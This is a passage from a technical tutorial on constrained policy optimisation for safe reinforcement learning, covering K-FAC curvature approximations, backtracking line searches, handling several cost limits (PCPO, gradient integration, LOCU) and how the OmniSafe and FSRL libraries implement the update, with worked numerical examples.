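Other methods avoid the iterative solve by approximating H with a matrix that is quick to invert. *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher* (2026) describes choosing among these approximations as a trade-off between computing time and accuracy. The best-known is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For each layer of the network, it approximates the corresponding block of H by A ⊗ G, the matrix formed by replacing each entry of A with that entry times G. Here A is the average of aaᵀ over the layer's input vectors a, and G is the same average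 for the gradients at its outputs. The inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, so only the two small matrices need inverting. For the humanoid's network, these matrices would hold about 21,000 numbers in total, compared with 81 million in H. K-FAC loses accuracy because it ignores all interactions between layers and assumes a product structure within each one.

Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, applied K-FAC to constrained reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated point robot and a simulated car to reach a goal and, in a separate task, to press the right button, while avoiding hazards. They used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for a million steps per run, with three random seeds. The method updated its estimates of A and G on every minibatch and their eigendecompositions every ten steps. On the point robot's goal task, CPO earned the most reward, but its average cost of 28.05 exceeded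 the limit, while KFCPO's cost of 21.46 was within it. On the car's goal task, KFCPO's cost was 16.07, and CPO again exceeded the limit. KFCPO's return was higher than that of the best baseline that met the limit, by 50.2 per cent on the point robot's goal task and 10.3 per cent on the car's. On both button tasks, only KFCPO met the limit consistently.

Lim and Yoo attribute CPO's violations partly to truncated conjugate gradients, but their experiment can't establish that because KFCPO differs from CPO in much more than the solver. KFCPO mixes the reward and cost directions instead of solving the update problem. The weights depend on how close the cost is to its limit, and they start shifting toward the cost before the policy reaches that limit. KFCPO also uses a KL threshold of 0.005 and undoes any minibatch update that exceeds it. Lim and Yoo did no run that changed only the solver, and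 they report no timings.

The baselines also give reason to doubt the explanation. PPO-Lag, a first-order method with a learned penalty on cost, never solves a system with H, yet it exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. TRPO-Lag adds the same kind of penalty to TRPO, which uses conjugate gradients, and it met the limit on the point robot's goal task. Truncation may have contributed to CPO's violations, but something else must account for many of the other violations.

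The point robot's policy on the goal task has about 8,200 parameters, so its H would fit in 270 megabytes, which is small enough for a direct test. A program could build and factorise H at a few updates during training, compute the exact H⁻¹b and compare the step it gives with the truncated one. K-FAC could also help conjugate gradients as a *preconditioner*. It would rescale the system so that the curvatures are closer together, and the iterations would then correct K-FAC's approximation errors. In the running example, dividing each equation by the matching diagonal entry of H turns the matrix into the identity, so a single iteration gives the exact answer.

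## Shrinking the proposed step until it passes the checks

Even with exact solutions for H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, the proposed step is optimal only for the linear and quadratic approximations. The program therefore applies the step provisionally and uses the recorded data to compute the surrogate reward, the surrogate cost and the KL divergence. If any of these is unacceptable, it shortens the step and tries again, a procedure called a *backtracking line search*. Schulman and colleagues report that without it TRPO occasionally took large steps that catastrophically degraded performance, but they give no figures for how often this happened.

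### Why the full step can fail

The ratio π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) in the surrogate cost is not linear in the parameters, so the surrogate can differ from its linear approximation. In the running example, suppose the surrogate cost rises by x₁ + 8x₁² instead of x₁, which happens if the cost advantage is a suitable quadratic function of the first action number. With c = −0.05, the proposed step has x₁ = 0.05 and should raise the surrogate cost by 0.05, exactly to the limit, but it raises it by 0.07. The surrogate reward can also be nonlinear.

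The KL divergence also has terms beyond the quadratic one. Take a policy that draws one number from a normal distribution and learns the logarithm of the standard deviation. If that parameter changes by x, the quadratic approximation of the divergence is x², so δ = 0.01 allows x = 0.1. The exact divergence of the new policy from the old is

> ½(e²ˣ − 1 − 2x)

At x = 0.1 this divergence is 0.0107, which is over the bound. The divergence from the old policy to the new one is 0.0094, so the same step passes if the check uses that direction. OmniSafe and FSRL both measure from old to new, although CPO's bound uses new to old.

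Inexact solves are another source of error. In the previous section, stopping the solve for b = (1, 1) after one iteration gave a step that raised the linearised cost by 0.137 when the limit allowed only 0.05. The line search would catch this because it computes the surrogate cost directly, without using the faulty H⁻¹b.

### The procedure and its three tests

1. Start with the fraction t = 1.
2. Set the parameters to θ_k + tx and compute the surrogate reward, the surrogate cost and the average KL divergence.
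3. If the policy passes every test, keep it and stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply t by a fixed factor, such as 0.8, and return to line 2.
5. If the number of trials reaches its limit without success, restore θ_k.

A trial needs only the network's outputs for the recorded states. It involves no gradients or Fisher-vector products, so even twenty trials add little computation.

Shortening the step helps when curvature makes the predictions inaccurate, because halving the step halves the predicted changes but cuts the second-order errors to about a quarter. OmniSafe and FSRL both multiply the step by 0.8 after each failed trial. OmniSafe allows 20 trials and FSRL allows 10, so the smallest fractions of the full step they try are 0.014 and 0.134. Both apply the following tests.

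| Quantity | Requirement | When the test applies |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | At most δ | Always |
| Change in surrogate cost | At most max(−c, 0) | Always |
| Change in surrogate reward | Not negative | Only when c is negative |

The proposed step usually reaches the quadratic bound exactly, and the KL test has no tolerance, so the full step is rejected if the actual KL is even slightly above the quadratic estimate. In the example with the standard deviation, an excess of 7 per cent shortens the step by a fifth. OmniSafe's tutorial on CPO shows a looser test that accepts a KL of up to 1.5 times δ. This avoids many such rejections but allows a larger change in behaviour than the user specified.

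The cost test lets the surrogate cost rise by at most −c, the room left below the limit. If the policy already violates the limit, the surrogate cost may not rise at all. As in the linearised constraint, the change in cost must be a total over a run, not a per-step average.

When the current policy violates a constraint, the pseudocode in the 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues uses a stricter test. The line search must satisfy the sample estimates of the constraints, which would mean bringing the surrogate cost down to the limit. A recovery step cannot pass that test. Requiring only that the cost not rise lets the policy make partial progress.

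The pseudocode does not mention a reward test, but the paper's appendix describes the line search as the same as TRPO's, which requires the surrogate reward to improve. Such a test could stop a violating policy from being repaired. In the running example with c = 0.14, the step that returns to the limit has a predicted reward change of −0.12, and every fraction of it loses reward too, so a reward test would reject them all.

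With c = 0.05, the repairing step should raise reward by 0.082, but without the test, the line search will accept the step even if the surrogate reward falls.

### A worked case

With c = −0.05, the proposed step is (0.05, 0.0661) and its predicted reward gain is 0.182. If the surrogate cost rises by x₁ + 8x₁², a fraction t of this step raises it by

> 0.05t + 0.02t²

We assume the surrogate reward is linear. The KL divergence is exactly quadratic for the two-parameter normal policy in the example, so a fraction t of the proposed step uses a fraction t² of the KL allowance.

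| Fraction t | Rise in surrogate cost | KL divergence | Reward gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0700 | 0.0100 | 0.182 | Fails the cost test |
| 0.8 | 0.0528 | 0.0064 | 0.146 | Fails the cost test |
| 0.64 | 0.0402 | 0.0041 | 0.117 | Passes |

The largest fraction of the proposed step that would pass the checks is about 0.77. A backtracking factor closer to 1 gets closer to this limit but needs more trials. With a factor of 0.9, the search accepts 0.729 of the step on the fourth trial, for a gain of 0.133. With a factor of ½, it accepts 0.5 on the second trial, for a gain of only 0.091.

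### A shorter step in the same direction

The accepted step is (0.032, 0.0423). Only the first parameter affects cost, but the line search also shortens the change in the second, which increases reward. It leaves 59 per cent of the KL allowance unused.

A better step is (0.0383, 0.0681), which sets x₁ to the value where the surrogate cost reaches its limit and uses the rest of the KL allowance on the second parameter. It gains 0.174, about 50% more than the line search achieved. The line search cannot reach this point because shrinking the original step keeps the ratio between the two parameters the same.

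One alternative is to solve the update problem again with a tighter cost limit. Reducing the allowance from 0.05 to 0.032 gives the step (0.032, 0.0689), which raises the surrogate cost by the same 0.0402 as the accepted step but gains 0.170. When there is only one cost limit, this takes almost no computation because q, r and s stay the same. If the KL test fails instead, the program could reduce δ in the same way.

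The line search shortens the step without changing its direction, which matters more when the solve was poor. The faulty step for b = (1, 1) was (0.141, −0.004), almost entirely along the first parameter. If the surrogates are linear, the search accepts this step on the sixth trial, scaled by t = 0.328. The cost then stays within the limit, but the gain is 0.044, compared with 0.12 for the exact solution.

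### Shortening a step that repairs a violation

Suppose the full step lands exactly on the linearised limit. Since bᵀx = −c, a fraction t of it leaves the cost at

> c + t·bᵀx = (1 − t)c

relative to the limit. For a policy that starts below the limit, this is negative, so a shorter step is on the safe side. For a policy that starts above it, part of the violation remains. With c = 0.1 and t = 0.64, the predicted violation after the update is 0.036. If every later update also accepted only 0.64 of its step, the violation would shrink to 36 per cent of its previous size each time without ever reaching zero.

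Shortening the repairing step is also an inefficient way to lower cost. Taking 0.64 of the repairing step (−0.1, 0.05) lowers the linearised cost by 0.064 and uses a KL divergence of 0.0041. A step in the recovery direction with the same divergence would lower it by 0.091, at a predicted loss of 0.091 in reward. The repairing step is calculated by dividing the KL allowance between cost and reward, assuming that the policy will take the full step. After the line search shortens it, the step no longer brings the policy back to the limit.

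### When every fraction fails

With exact gradients and smooth surrogates, a small enough fraction of the step will usually pass. Exceptions occur mainly at or very near the cost limit. At c = 0, the proposed step in the example is (0, 0.0707), which moves along the constraint plane. The linearised cost does not change along this step, so any upward curvature raises the surrogate cost at every fraction, and every fraction fails because the test allows no increase.

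A policy slightly above the limit has nearly the same problem. If the surrogate cost changes by −ct + 0.02t², where c is the violation and t is the fraction of the proposed step taken, the cost falls only when t is below c/0.02. When each trial shrinks the step by a factor of 0.8, all twenty trials fail for violations below about 0.0003, and all of the first ten fail for violations below about 0.0027. Larger violations may still allow only short steps. At c = 0.005, the first fraction to pass is 0.21.

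This may happen often. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two point-robot tasks, so the true c was close to zero for much of training. Solving for a target slightly below the limit would help, because the linearised cost would then fall along the step and offset some of the curvature.

Other causes include a budget too small for a strongly curved surrogate, an inexact solve that points the step the wrong way, and a sign error in the code. Logging the accepted fractions helps distinguish them. Repeated failures with c far from zero suggest a faulty direction. Steps that are regularly accepted at small fractions suggest that δ is too large for the approximations.

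If no trial step passes the checks, the usual response is to keep the old policy and collect new data. This requires a copy of the old parameters, because the trials have overwritten them. The pseudocode in skrl's *Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO)*, documentation for another reinforcement learning library, saves a backup of the policy before the first trial and sets a flag to restore it. OmniSafe returns a step of zero, while FSRL's code leaves the last rejected policy in place. garage has an option to accept a step that violates the conditions.

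Keeping the old policy is safe if it meets its cost limit, but if it violates the limit, the robot will behave unsafely for another round. The next batch will come from the same policy, so the program could combine it with the previous one to estimate c, g and b more accurately.

### Passing the tests and meeting the real limit

The line search checks each trial step on the same recorded data used to compute the proposed step. OmniSafe uses the batch that produced the gradients, and FSRL uses the minibatch that did. The checks can therefore catch errors caused by curvature or an inexact solve, but not errors in the data.

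Suppose sampling error makes the estimate of c −0.05 when the true value is −0.02. The closed form uses −0.05 to compute the step, and the cost test uses the same value to set the permitted rise. The step accepted in the worked case raises the cost by 0.0402, so the true cost is 0.02 above its limit even if the surrogate is perfect. Such errors can be large. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 10, the average over fifty runs has a standard error of about 1.4.

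A program could hold part of the batch out of the gradient calculation and use it only for the tests. This would expose some sampling errors but make the gradients noisier, and the held-out data would still come from states that the old policy visited. On Circle, a small change in steering might take the robot into parts of the plane that the old policy never reached.

The worst-case bound in the 2017 paper accounts for this change of states. It holds for any policy that satisfies the surrogate cost limit and the KL limit, including one produced by a shortened step. The bound is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. In the worked case, shortening the step lowers it by only 36 per cent, so it remains far too loose to rely on. The guarantee also assumes exact averages, but the line search has only sample estimates.

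The algorithm can measure the new policy's cost directly only after the robot has run that policy to collect the next batch of data. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues had the line search test the stricter cost, which leaves some room for error in the real one. The stricter cost includes a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state within 5 steps for the point robot on Circle and within 20 for the ant and the humanoid.

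In the comparison, this margin almost completely compensated for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO came close to meeting the true limit even without it. These results are encouraging for the whole procedure on those tasks, but they don't show how much the line search contributed, because CPO used it both with and without the margin.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change the trust region so that it contains only safe policies, meaning those that meet the cost limit. But a program that learns from samples must still estimate where the safe region ends.

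## Several cost constraints at once

A walking robot may have to stay upright, keep its body above a minimum height and put its feet down in rhythm while it follows a commanded speed. Each requirement becomes a cost with its own limit. The line search can test every surrogate cost separately, but the closed-form solution is harder to extend. With one limit, the unconstrained step shows whether the limit is active. With m limits, any subset of them may be active at the solution, so there are up to 2ᵐ possibilities, which is 4 for two limits and 262,144 for eighteen.

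### Finding the active limits

If we guess the active set, the rest is familiar algebra. Let J be the guessed set, and let B_J, r_J, S_J and c_J contain only the entries for the limits in J. Holding those limits with equality and ignoring the others gives

> λ = √((q − r_JᵀS_J⁻¹r_J)/(2δ − c_JᵀS_J⁻¹c_J))
>
> ν_J = S_J⁻¹(r_J + λc_J)
>
> x = H⁻¹(g − B_Jν_J)/λ

Because the problem is convex, a guessed set J gives the optimum if no multiplier in ν_J is negative and the step meets every limit outside J. The program can stop at the first set that passes both checks. If 2δ − c_JᵀS_J⁻¹c_J is negative, the planes in J meet only outside the trust region, so the program discards the set.

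In an example with three parameters, H is the identity, g = (1, 1, 1) and δ = 0.01. The first cost depends only on the first parameter and the second cost only on the second, so b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0). Each cost is 0.05 below its limit, so c₁ = c₂ = −0.05.

| Limits assumed active | λ | Multipliers ν | Step x | Gain gᵀx | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | none | (0.082, 0.082, 0.082) | 0.245 | Exceeds both limits by 0.032 |
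| First | 10.7 | 0.465 | (0.05, 0.094, 0.094) | 0.237 | Exceeds the second limit by 0.044 |
| Second | 10.7 | 0.465 | (0.094, 0.05, 0.094) | 0.237 | Exceeds the first limit by 0.044 |
| Both | 8.16 | 0.592 and 0.592 | (0.05, 0.05, 0.122) | 0.222 | Passes |

Enforcing only the first limit increases the excess over the second, because the KL allowance that the first parameter no longer uses goes to the other two. A limit that the unconstrained step satisfies can therefore become active when another limit is enforced. If the second limit had a slack of 0.09, the unconstrained step would satisfy it, but the step that enforces only the first limit would not. The solution would then be (0.05, 0.09, 0.097), with both limits active.

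The opposite can happen when the cost gradients point in similar directions. Let H be the 2 × 2 identity, g = (1, 1), b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0.8, 0.6), again with 0.05 of room under each limit. The unconstrained step (0.1, 0.1) exceeds the first limit by 0.05 and the second by 0.09. The best permitted step is (−0.039, 0.136), which reaches the second limit and leaves 0.089 of room under the first. A program that assumed both limits were active would return the point where the two lines cross, (0.05, 0.017), with a gain of 0.067 instead of 0.097. The multiplier for the first limit is negative there (−⅓), which shows that the assumption was wrong.

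With three or four limits, a program can try every set, because each attempt involves only a tiny matrix. With many more, it needs an orderly search or a general convex solver.

### Can one step reach every limit?

If any limit is violated, the program must first find out whether some step in the trust region meets them all. The direct way is to look for the smallest step that does:

> minimise ½xᵀHx subject to Bᵀx + c ≤ 0

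The update problem is feasible exactly when this minimum is at most δ. For fixed multipliers ν, the Lagrangian ½xᵀHx + νᵀ(Bᵀx + c) is lowest at x = −H⁻¹Bν. Substituting that step gives the dual:

> maximise νᵀc − ½νᵀSν over ν ≥ 0

This problem has no λ, so it is a quadratic program with one unknown per limit. Its maximum is the KL divergence needed to satisfy all the limits. For a single violated limit, the maximum is c²/(2s), and requiring this to be at most δ gives the earlier test c² ≤ 2δs.

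The earlier test can give the wrong answer when applied to each limit separately. In the running example, with H = diag(1, 4), let b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (−1, 0), with both costs 0.05 over their limits. Correcting either violation alone requires a KL divergence of 0.00125, an eighth of the allowance. But the first limit requires x₁ ≤ −0.05 and the second requires x₁ ≥ 0.05, so no step of any size can meet both. In the quadratic program, setting the multipliers to ν₁ = ν₂ = t makes νᵀSν zero, and the objective 0.1t grows without bound as t increases.

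Testing each limit separately can also give the wrong answer when the two limits don't conflict. With b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (0, 1), c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.06, the first repair needs a KL divergence of 0.005 and the second needs 0.0072. Each fits within δ = 0.01, but making both repairs in one update needs 0.0122.

A program can often stop before it finds the maximum because, by weak duality, any ν ≥ 0 whose objective exceeds δ proves that the update problem is infeasible. For the two opposing limits, ν = (0.2, 0.2) gives an objective of 0.02, which is twice δ.

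### When the KL bound has no price

The step formula divides by λ. With one limit, λ is zero only if the reward and cost gradients are parallel. With several limits, a small change to the running example can make λ zero.

Adding a second cost with b₂ = (0, 1) and c₂ = −0.05 to the running example with c₁ = −0.05 gives the limits x₁ ≤ 0.05 and x₂ ≤ 0.05. Increasing either parameter raises reward, so the best step is the corner (0.05, 0.05), with a predicted gain of 0.15. Its KL divergence is 0.00625, so the trust region does not restrict it and λ\* = 0. The multipliers are ν\* = (1, 2), which makes g − Bν\* zero, and the formula for the step becomes 0/0.

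The common practice of adding 10⁻⁸ to λ to avoid dividing by zero makes this worse. If the solver returns exactly ν = (1, 2), the step is zero. If the first multiplier is too small by one part in a million, the numerator is (10⁻⁶, 0) and the step is (100, 0).

The corner is still easy to find. When g − B_JS_J⁻¹r_J is zero for the active set, the step is the smallest one that puts every limit in J at equality:

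> x₀ = −H⁻¹B_JS_J⁻¹c_J

In the example, this gives (0.05, 0.05). A general solver that works with x directly also avoids the difficulty, because it never divides by λ.

If g is nearly, but not exactly, a linear combination of the cost gradients, the same problem arises as when there is one limit and g is nearly parallel to its cost gradient. For example, suppose we add a third parameter with H₃₃ = 1, a reward gradient of 0.001 and no effect on either cost. The exact solution moves this parameter by 0.087, which uses more than a third of the KL allowance for a predicted gain of 0.00009.

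### Nearly parallel cost gradients

Limits on similar quantities, such as a robot's speed and its energy use, tend to have similar gradients. Suppose two cost gradients have length 1 in the H⁻¹ norm and correlation 0.99. Then

> S = [1, 0.99; 0.99, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues of S are 1.99 and 0.01, so its condition number, their ratio, is 199. Inverting S multiplies an error along (1, 1) by about a half and an error along (1, −1) by 100.

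The multipliers ν = S⁻¹(r + λc) are sensitive in the same way. If λ = 10 and the estimate of c₁ is 0.001 too high while that of c₂ is 0.001 too low, λc changes by (0.01, −0.01) and ν changes by (1, −1). If both multipliers were about 0.6, the second is now negative, and the active set will change. The step moves by 0.014 in the H norm, a tenth of the trust region's radius. The two constraint planes meet at an angle of only 8 degrees, so a slight shift of either moves their intersection a long way.

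Adding a small ridge εI to S can limit the sensitivity, but an active cost then exceeds its linearised limit by εν/λ. With ε = 0.01, ν = 0.6 and λ = 10, the excess is 0.0006.

Different units also make S ill-conditioned, even if the gradients are perpendicular. Multiplying one cost by 100 multiplies its diagonal entry in S by 10,000. Dividing each bₖ and cₖ by √sₖ, where sₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of S, removes this problem completely. Every diagonal entry becomes 1 and each limit still permits the same steps, but the rescaling doesn't reduce correlation between the gradients.

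### Projecting onto one limit at a time

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) presents PCPO, a method that avoids the multipliers altogether. PCPO first takes the unconstrained step x and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised limit. If distance is measured with H, the second move is

> x ← x − max(0, (bᵀx + c)/s) H⁻¹b

PCPO can also use Euclidean distance, which replaces H⁻¹b with b and s with bᵀb, saving one conjugate-gradient solve per limit. For several limits, OmniSafe's tutorial *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* suggests projecting onto each one in turn.

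Even with one limit, the projected step gives up some reward. In the running example with c = −0.05, PCPO moves from (0.1, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.05) and gains 0.15, compared with 0.182 for CPO. The projection removes the excess cost but does not use the KL allowance that this frees. With two limits, the three-parameter example ends at (0.05, 0.05, 0.082), with a gain of 0.182 instead of 0.222.

When cost gradients are correlated, the result also depends on the order, as Lim and Yoo show algebraically. The earlier example with b₂ = (0.8, 0.6) illustrates the effect:

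| Method | Step x | Gain gᵀx | ½xᵀHx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto limit 1, then limit 2 | (0.01, 0.07) | 0.080 | 0.0025 |
| Project onto limit 2, then limit 1 | (0.028, 0.046) | 0.074 | 0.0015 |
| Solve the update problem | (−0.039, 0.136) | 0.097 | 0.01 |

The second order happens to find the permitted point nearest to the unconstrained step, but that point gives the least reward. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, the second projection can make the step violate the first limit again, so one pass may not be enough.

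When a single limit is violated, the projection keeps the update's problem feasible, an advantage the 2020 paper claims for every update, but the step may leave the trust region. With c = 0.2 in the running example, PCPO takes the step (−0.2, 0.05), which reaches the limit with a KL divergence of 0.025, two and a half times δ. OmniSafe's general bound on this divergence for a violating start is δ + c²/(2s) in the notation here. No point satisfies both of the opposing limits in the feasibility example, so the projections alternate between x₁ = −0.05 and x₁ = 0.05 indefinitely.

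### Repairing several violations

With several violated limits, a recovery step has to divide the KL allowance among them, and published methods do this differently.

The simplest choice is to repair one limit per update. Another is to add up the gradients of the violated costs, which is what Lim and Yoo do in the version of CPO that they use as a baseline. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching*, a draft about matching buy and sell orders on an exchange, analyse a step that lowers the total squared violation

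> ½ Σₖ max(0, cₖ)²

The gradient of this sum is Σ cₖbₖ over the violated limits, so larger violations get more weight. Cheng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step along −H⁻¹ times this gradient lowers the sum. But the recovery formula in their algorithm instead uses the unweighted sum of all the cost gradients, including those of satisfied limits, and the resulting step can make a violation worse. For example, if b₁ = (1, 0) with c₁ = 0.2, and b₂ = (−2, 0) with its limit satisfied by a wide margin, the gradients sum to (−1, 0). The step then increases x₁ and raises the first cost, which already exceeds its limit.

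The same draft has the wrong sign on the νᵀc term in the dual and repeats the 2017 paper's factor-of-two error, so anyone implementing the method should rederive the formulas.

It contains a rare test of recovery. With the recovery step, the policy violated its limits 2.5 per cent of the time and needed 5 steps to return after a violation. Without it, the figures were 5.5 per cent and 15 steps. The result supports having some recovery step, but it cannot show which of the two formulas works.

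*Gradient integration* handles all the limits together. Kim, Lee and Oh, in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, start from the program in the feasibility test, which finds the smallest step that meets every limit. They add a small safety margin to each violation cₖ, then cap the result at √(2δsₖ), the largest reduction that a step in the trust region can achieve. If the resulting step is still too long, they shorten it to the KL bound. The cap prevents one very large violation from dominating the direction and, apart from the margin, makes the step independent of each cost's units.

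Kim, Lee and Oh prove that gradient integration satisfies every limit after finitely many updates if the trust region is small enough. The proof assumes that the costs are convex functions of the parameters and that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. Convexity makes the linearised limits compatible, because the linear approximation of a convex function never lies above the function. A neural network's costs need not be convex, so opposing gradients can leave the program without a solution even though a safe policy exists elsewhere.

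LOCU's recovery uses a *Pareto descent* direction, which lowers every violated cost at once. It averages the violated costs' gradients, choosing nonnegative weights that sum to one and minimize the average's H⁻¹ norm, and moves against that average. Every violated cost with a positive weight falls by the same amount.

The table applies these rules to the running example with b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (0, 1), c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.06. Every step is as long as the KL bound allows, and the safety margin in gradient integration is zero.

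| Recovery rule | Step x | c₁ afterwards | c₂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest violation only | (−0.141, 0) | 0.159 | 0.060 |
| Sum of the violated costs' gradients | (−0.126, −0.032) | 0.174 | 0.028 |
| Total squared violation | (−0.141, −0.007) | 0.159 | 0.053 |
| Gradient integration | (−0.108, −0.046) | 0.192 | 0.014 |
| Pareto descent (LOCU) | (−0.063, −0.063) | 0.237 | −0.003 |

Pareto descent makes the least progress on the larger violation here because it ignores the sizes of the violations. Its step also depends on the units of the costs. If we measure the second cost in units a tenth as large, b₂ and c₂ become ten times bigger and the LOCU step becomes (−0.139, −0.014), while the gradient-integration step stays the same.

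If one limit clearly matters more than the others, a program can rank them. Tangri and Calliess, for example, repair the mean cost before the bound on rare, high-cost runs. Limits on balance, height and foot timing have no obvious order.

### LOCU: fewer limits and better coordinates

Lim and Yoo designed LOCU for updates with many overlapping limits. Each update first computes H⁻¹g, and H⁻¹bₖ for every cost k. LOCU then uses the single-limit test to remove every limit that no step in the trust region could exceed. It also drops costs whose gradients are nearly zero (√sₖ below 0.01 by default), even when their limits are violated, because such gradients are of little use in repairing a violation.

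LOCU groups the remaining limits whose gradients are nearly parallel. From each group it picks the limit with the least room relative to √sₖ, and only the chosen gradients help define the space in which it searches for a step. The program still enforces every remaining limit, so grouping cannot hide a linearised violation, but it can exclude better steps. Lim and Yoo argue that the loss is negligible because two grouped costs respond almost identically within the trust region. But at the thresholds they tested, their bound on the difference between the two responses ranges from 32 to 63 per cent of the largest response the trust region allows. Final returns were still very similar at all of those thresholds.

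The next stage builds coordinates for the search. Let V have H⁻¹g and the chosen H⁻¹bₖ as its columns. The matrix O = VᵀHV then contains q, r and S for the chosen costs, and *Löwdin orthogonalisation* sets

> E = V O^(−1/2)

The columns of E are perpendicular unit vectors under H, so the trust region is again a ball in the coordinates they define. The more familiar Gram–Schmidt method processes the columns one at a time, in order. Given two directions 60 degrees apart, it keeps the first and turns the second by 30 degrees, whereas Löwdin's method turns each by 15 degrees.

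In exact arithmetic, the choice between Gram–Schmidt and Löwdin's method makes no difference, even with noisy gradients, because any set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space gives the same step. The choice matters only through rounding and the small constants that keep O invertible. Lim and Yoo compared the two methods on a Circle task with nine limits and artificial noise in the observations. Löwdin's method beat Gram–Schmidt with a random or reversed order, but generally did worse than Gram–Schmidt with the original order. Its modest benefit is that the user doesn't have to find a good order.

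In these coordinates LOCU searches for the active set:

1. Compute the unconstrained step, and stop if it meets every limit.
2. Put the limit that it exceeds most into J.
3. Compute the step and multipliers for J.
4. If any multiplier is negative, remove the limit with the most negative one from J and return to line 3.
5. If the step exceeds any limit outside J, add the one that it exceeds most and return to line 3.
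6. Otherwise, stop.

In the three-parameter example, the search goes from no active limits to one and then to both. In the example with b₂ = (0.8, 0.6), only the second limit becomes active. When the part of g left after removing the active gradients is almost zero, LOCU returns x₀, which handles the case λ = 0. Because limits can enter and leave J, a program should cap the number of passes in case rounding errors make the search cycle.

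LOCU stops optimizing reward as soon as one of the remaining limits is violated, even slightly. With c = 0.05 in the single-cost running example, CPO repairs the violation and raises predicted reward by 0.082, while LOCU takes the full recovery step (−0.141, 0), which lowers it by 0.141 and brings the cost 0.091 below the limit. This margin may prevent another violation soon afterwards, but noise in a cost near its limit will trigger many such steps.

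During recovery, LOCU also requires the satisfied costs to stay within their limits. A step of zero always meets that requirement, so the recovery problem has a solution even when violated limits conflict, but the solution may not be useful. If two violated costs have exactly opposite gradients, the Pareto direction is zero and the policy doesn't change. Enforcing a satisfied limit can also change the step's direction so much that one of the violated costs rises, because only the original direction is guaranteed to reduce every violated cost.

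### LOCU in simulation

Lim and Yoo tested LOCU with simulated robots. A ball, a car and a drone moved around a circle with limits on leaving a strip and on moving too fast, and harder versions added a minimum speed. Cassie, a two-legged robot, and Laikago, a four-legged one, followed speed commands under limits on balance, height and foot timing. In another task, Cassie had to reach goals with further limits on speed, energy and contact with hazards. The legged robots started from policies that violated several limits at once.

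The baselines included Kim, Lee and Oh's policy update, two methods that switch between raising reward and lowering a cost, and penalty methods that use a feedback controller to adjust their multipliers. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| Test | LOCU | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, two limits | Met all limits; best return among methods that did so with the ball and the drone | Penalty methods based on PPO did not reliably follow the circle |
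| Ball on Circle, stricter minimum speed | Met all limits; return fell by about 21 per cent | Return fell by 26–49 per cent, with frequent violations |
| Ball on Circle, up to nine overlapping limits | Met all limits; return fell by about 21 per cent | Return fell by 13–32 per cent, with frequent violations |
| Cassie and Laikago, three limits | Met all limits with one of the two best returns | Gradient integration did about as well |
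| Cassie reaching goals, six limits | Met all limits | Gradient integration put its recovery effort into the wrong limits |

When limits overlapped, at least one baseline lost less return than LOCU, though possibly by violating limits. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the versions with more limits lowered the top speed by up to a tenth, and reward on Circle is proportional to speed.

The six-limit task gives the clearest evidence for LOCU. At the start, the tilt and height costs were about 30 times their limits and had much larger entries in S than the energy and hazard costs. Lim and Yoo blame the resulting ill-conditioning for the failure of gradient integration. They also tried Clarabel, a modern general-purpose convex solver, on the update with and without LOCU's coordinates. Without them, Clarabel improved recovery only partly, although it flagged just 2 of about 24,900 solutions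 as inaccurate. With them, it came closest to LOCU in both return and cost, but with some violations.

So the solver probably didn't cause the trouble, but the comparison doesn't prove that the coordinates did, because the two versions also had different recovery objectives. The first minimised the total excess over all the limits, while the second minimised the total excess over only the violated limits and enforced the rest. Lim and Yoo also didn't report a run that only divided each bₖ and cₖ by √sₖ, which would show how much of the trouble came from units.

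Removing parts of LOCU gives some further evidence. In one variant, Lim and Yoo scaled each direction to length 1 but kept the original angles, and training was slower than with CPO. When they also removed the screening and grouping, some runs ended with less than half of LOCU's return. The first variant is computed as if the directions were perpendicular, so its KL bound is wrong. Its result shows that the coordinates must be perpendicular, which Gram–Schmidt would also achieve.

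Lim and Yoo tested LOCU with redundant limits by adding two looser copies of each limit to Cassie's six-limit task, for a total of eighteen. The copies did not change which policies were safe. LOCU kept its return and still met every limit at the end of training. By then, on average, only 4.9 limits remained after screening and the search space had fewer than three dimensions.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and PCPO was not among the baselines, so the objections to successive projection rest on the algebra. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that LOCU is not guaranteed to converge to the best safe policy, and that the computation for m + 1 conjugate-gradient solves per update could be a concern. On one desktop computer, training the ball took 17 minutes with two limits and 25 minutes with nine, while a penalty method based on TRPO took 16 and 17 minutes. A second implementation, for a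 point robot, processed the limits in parallel on the graphics processor, and going from six limits to fifteen added 25 seconds to a run of about ten minutes.

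## How public code carries out the update

Several public code bases implement CPO. Achiam and colleagues released theirs as a module for rllab, an older reinforcement learning library, with a point robot's gathering task as the example. OpenAI's safety-starter-agents accompanies the benchmark study by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. According to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents by openai*, it contains CPO, as well as PPO and TRPO with and without a learned penalty on cost. OmniSafe and FSRL include their source code in their documentation, so we can follow it line by line with the running example. Most of the formulas in OmniSafe's July 2026 copy and FSRL's June 2026 copy are correct, but a few lines in each change the update considerably.

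### From symbols to variable names

Both programs compute the reward gradient, solve for H⁻¹g, do the same for the cost gradient, pick a case, compute the multipliers and run the line search.

| Symbol | OmniSafe | FSRL |
|---|---|---|
| g | `grad` | `grad_g` |
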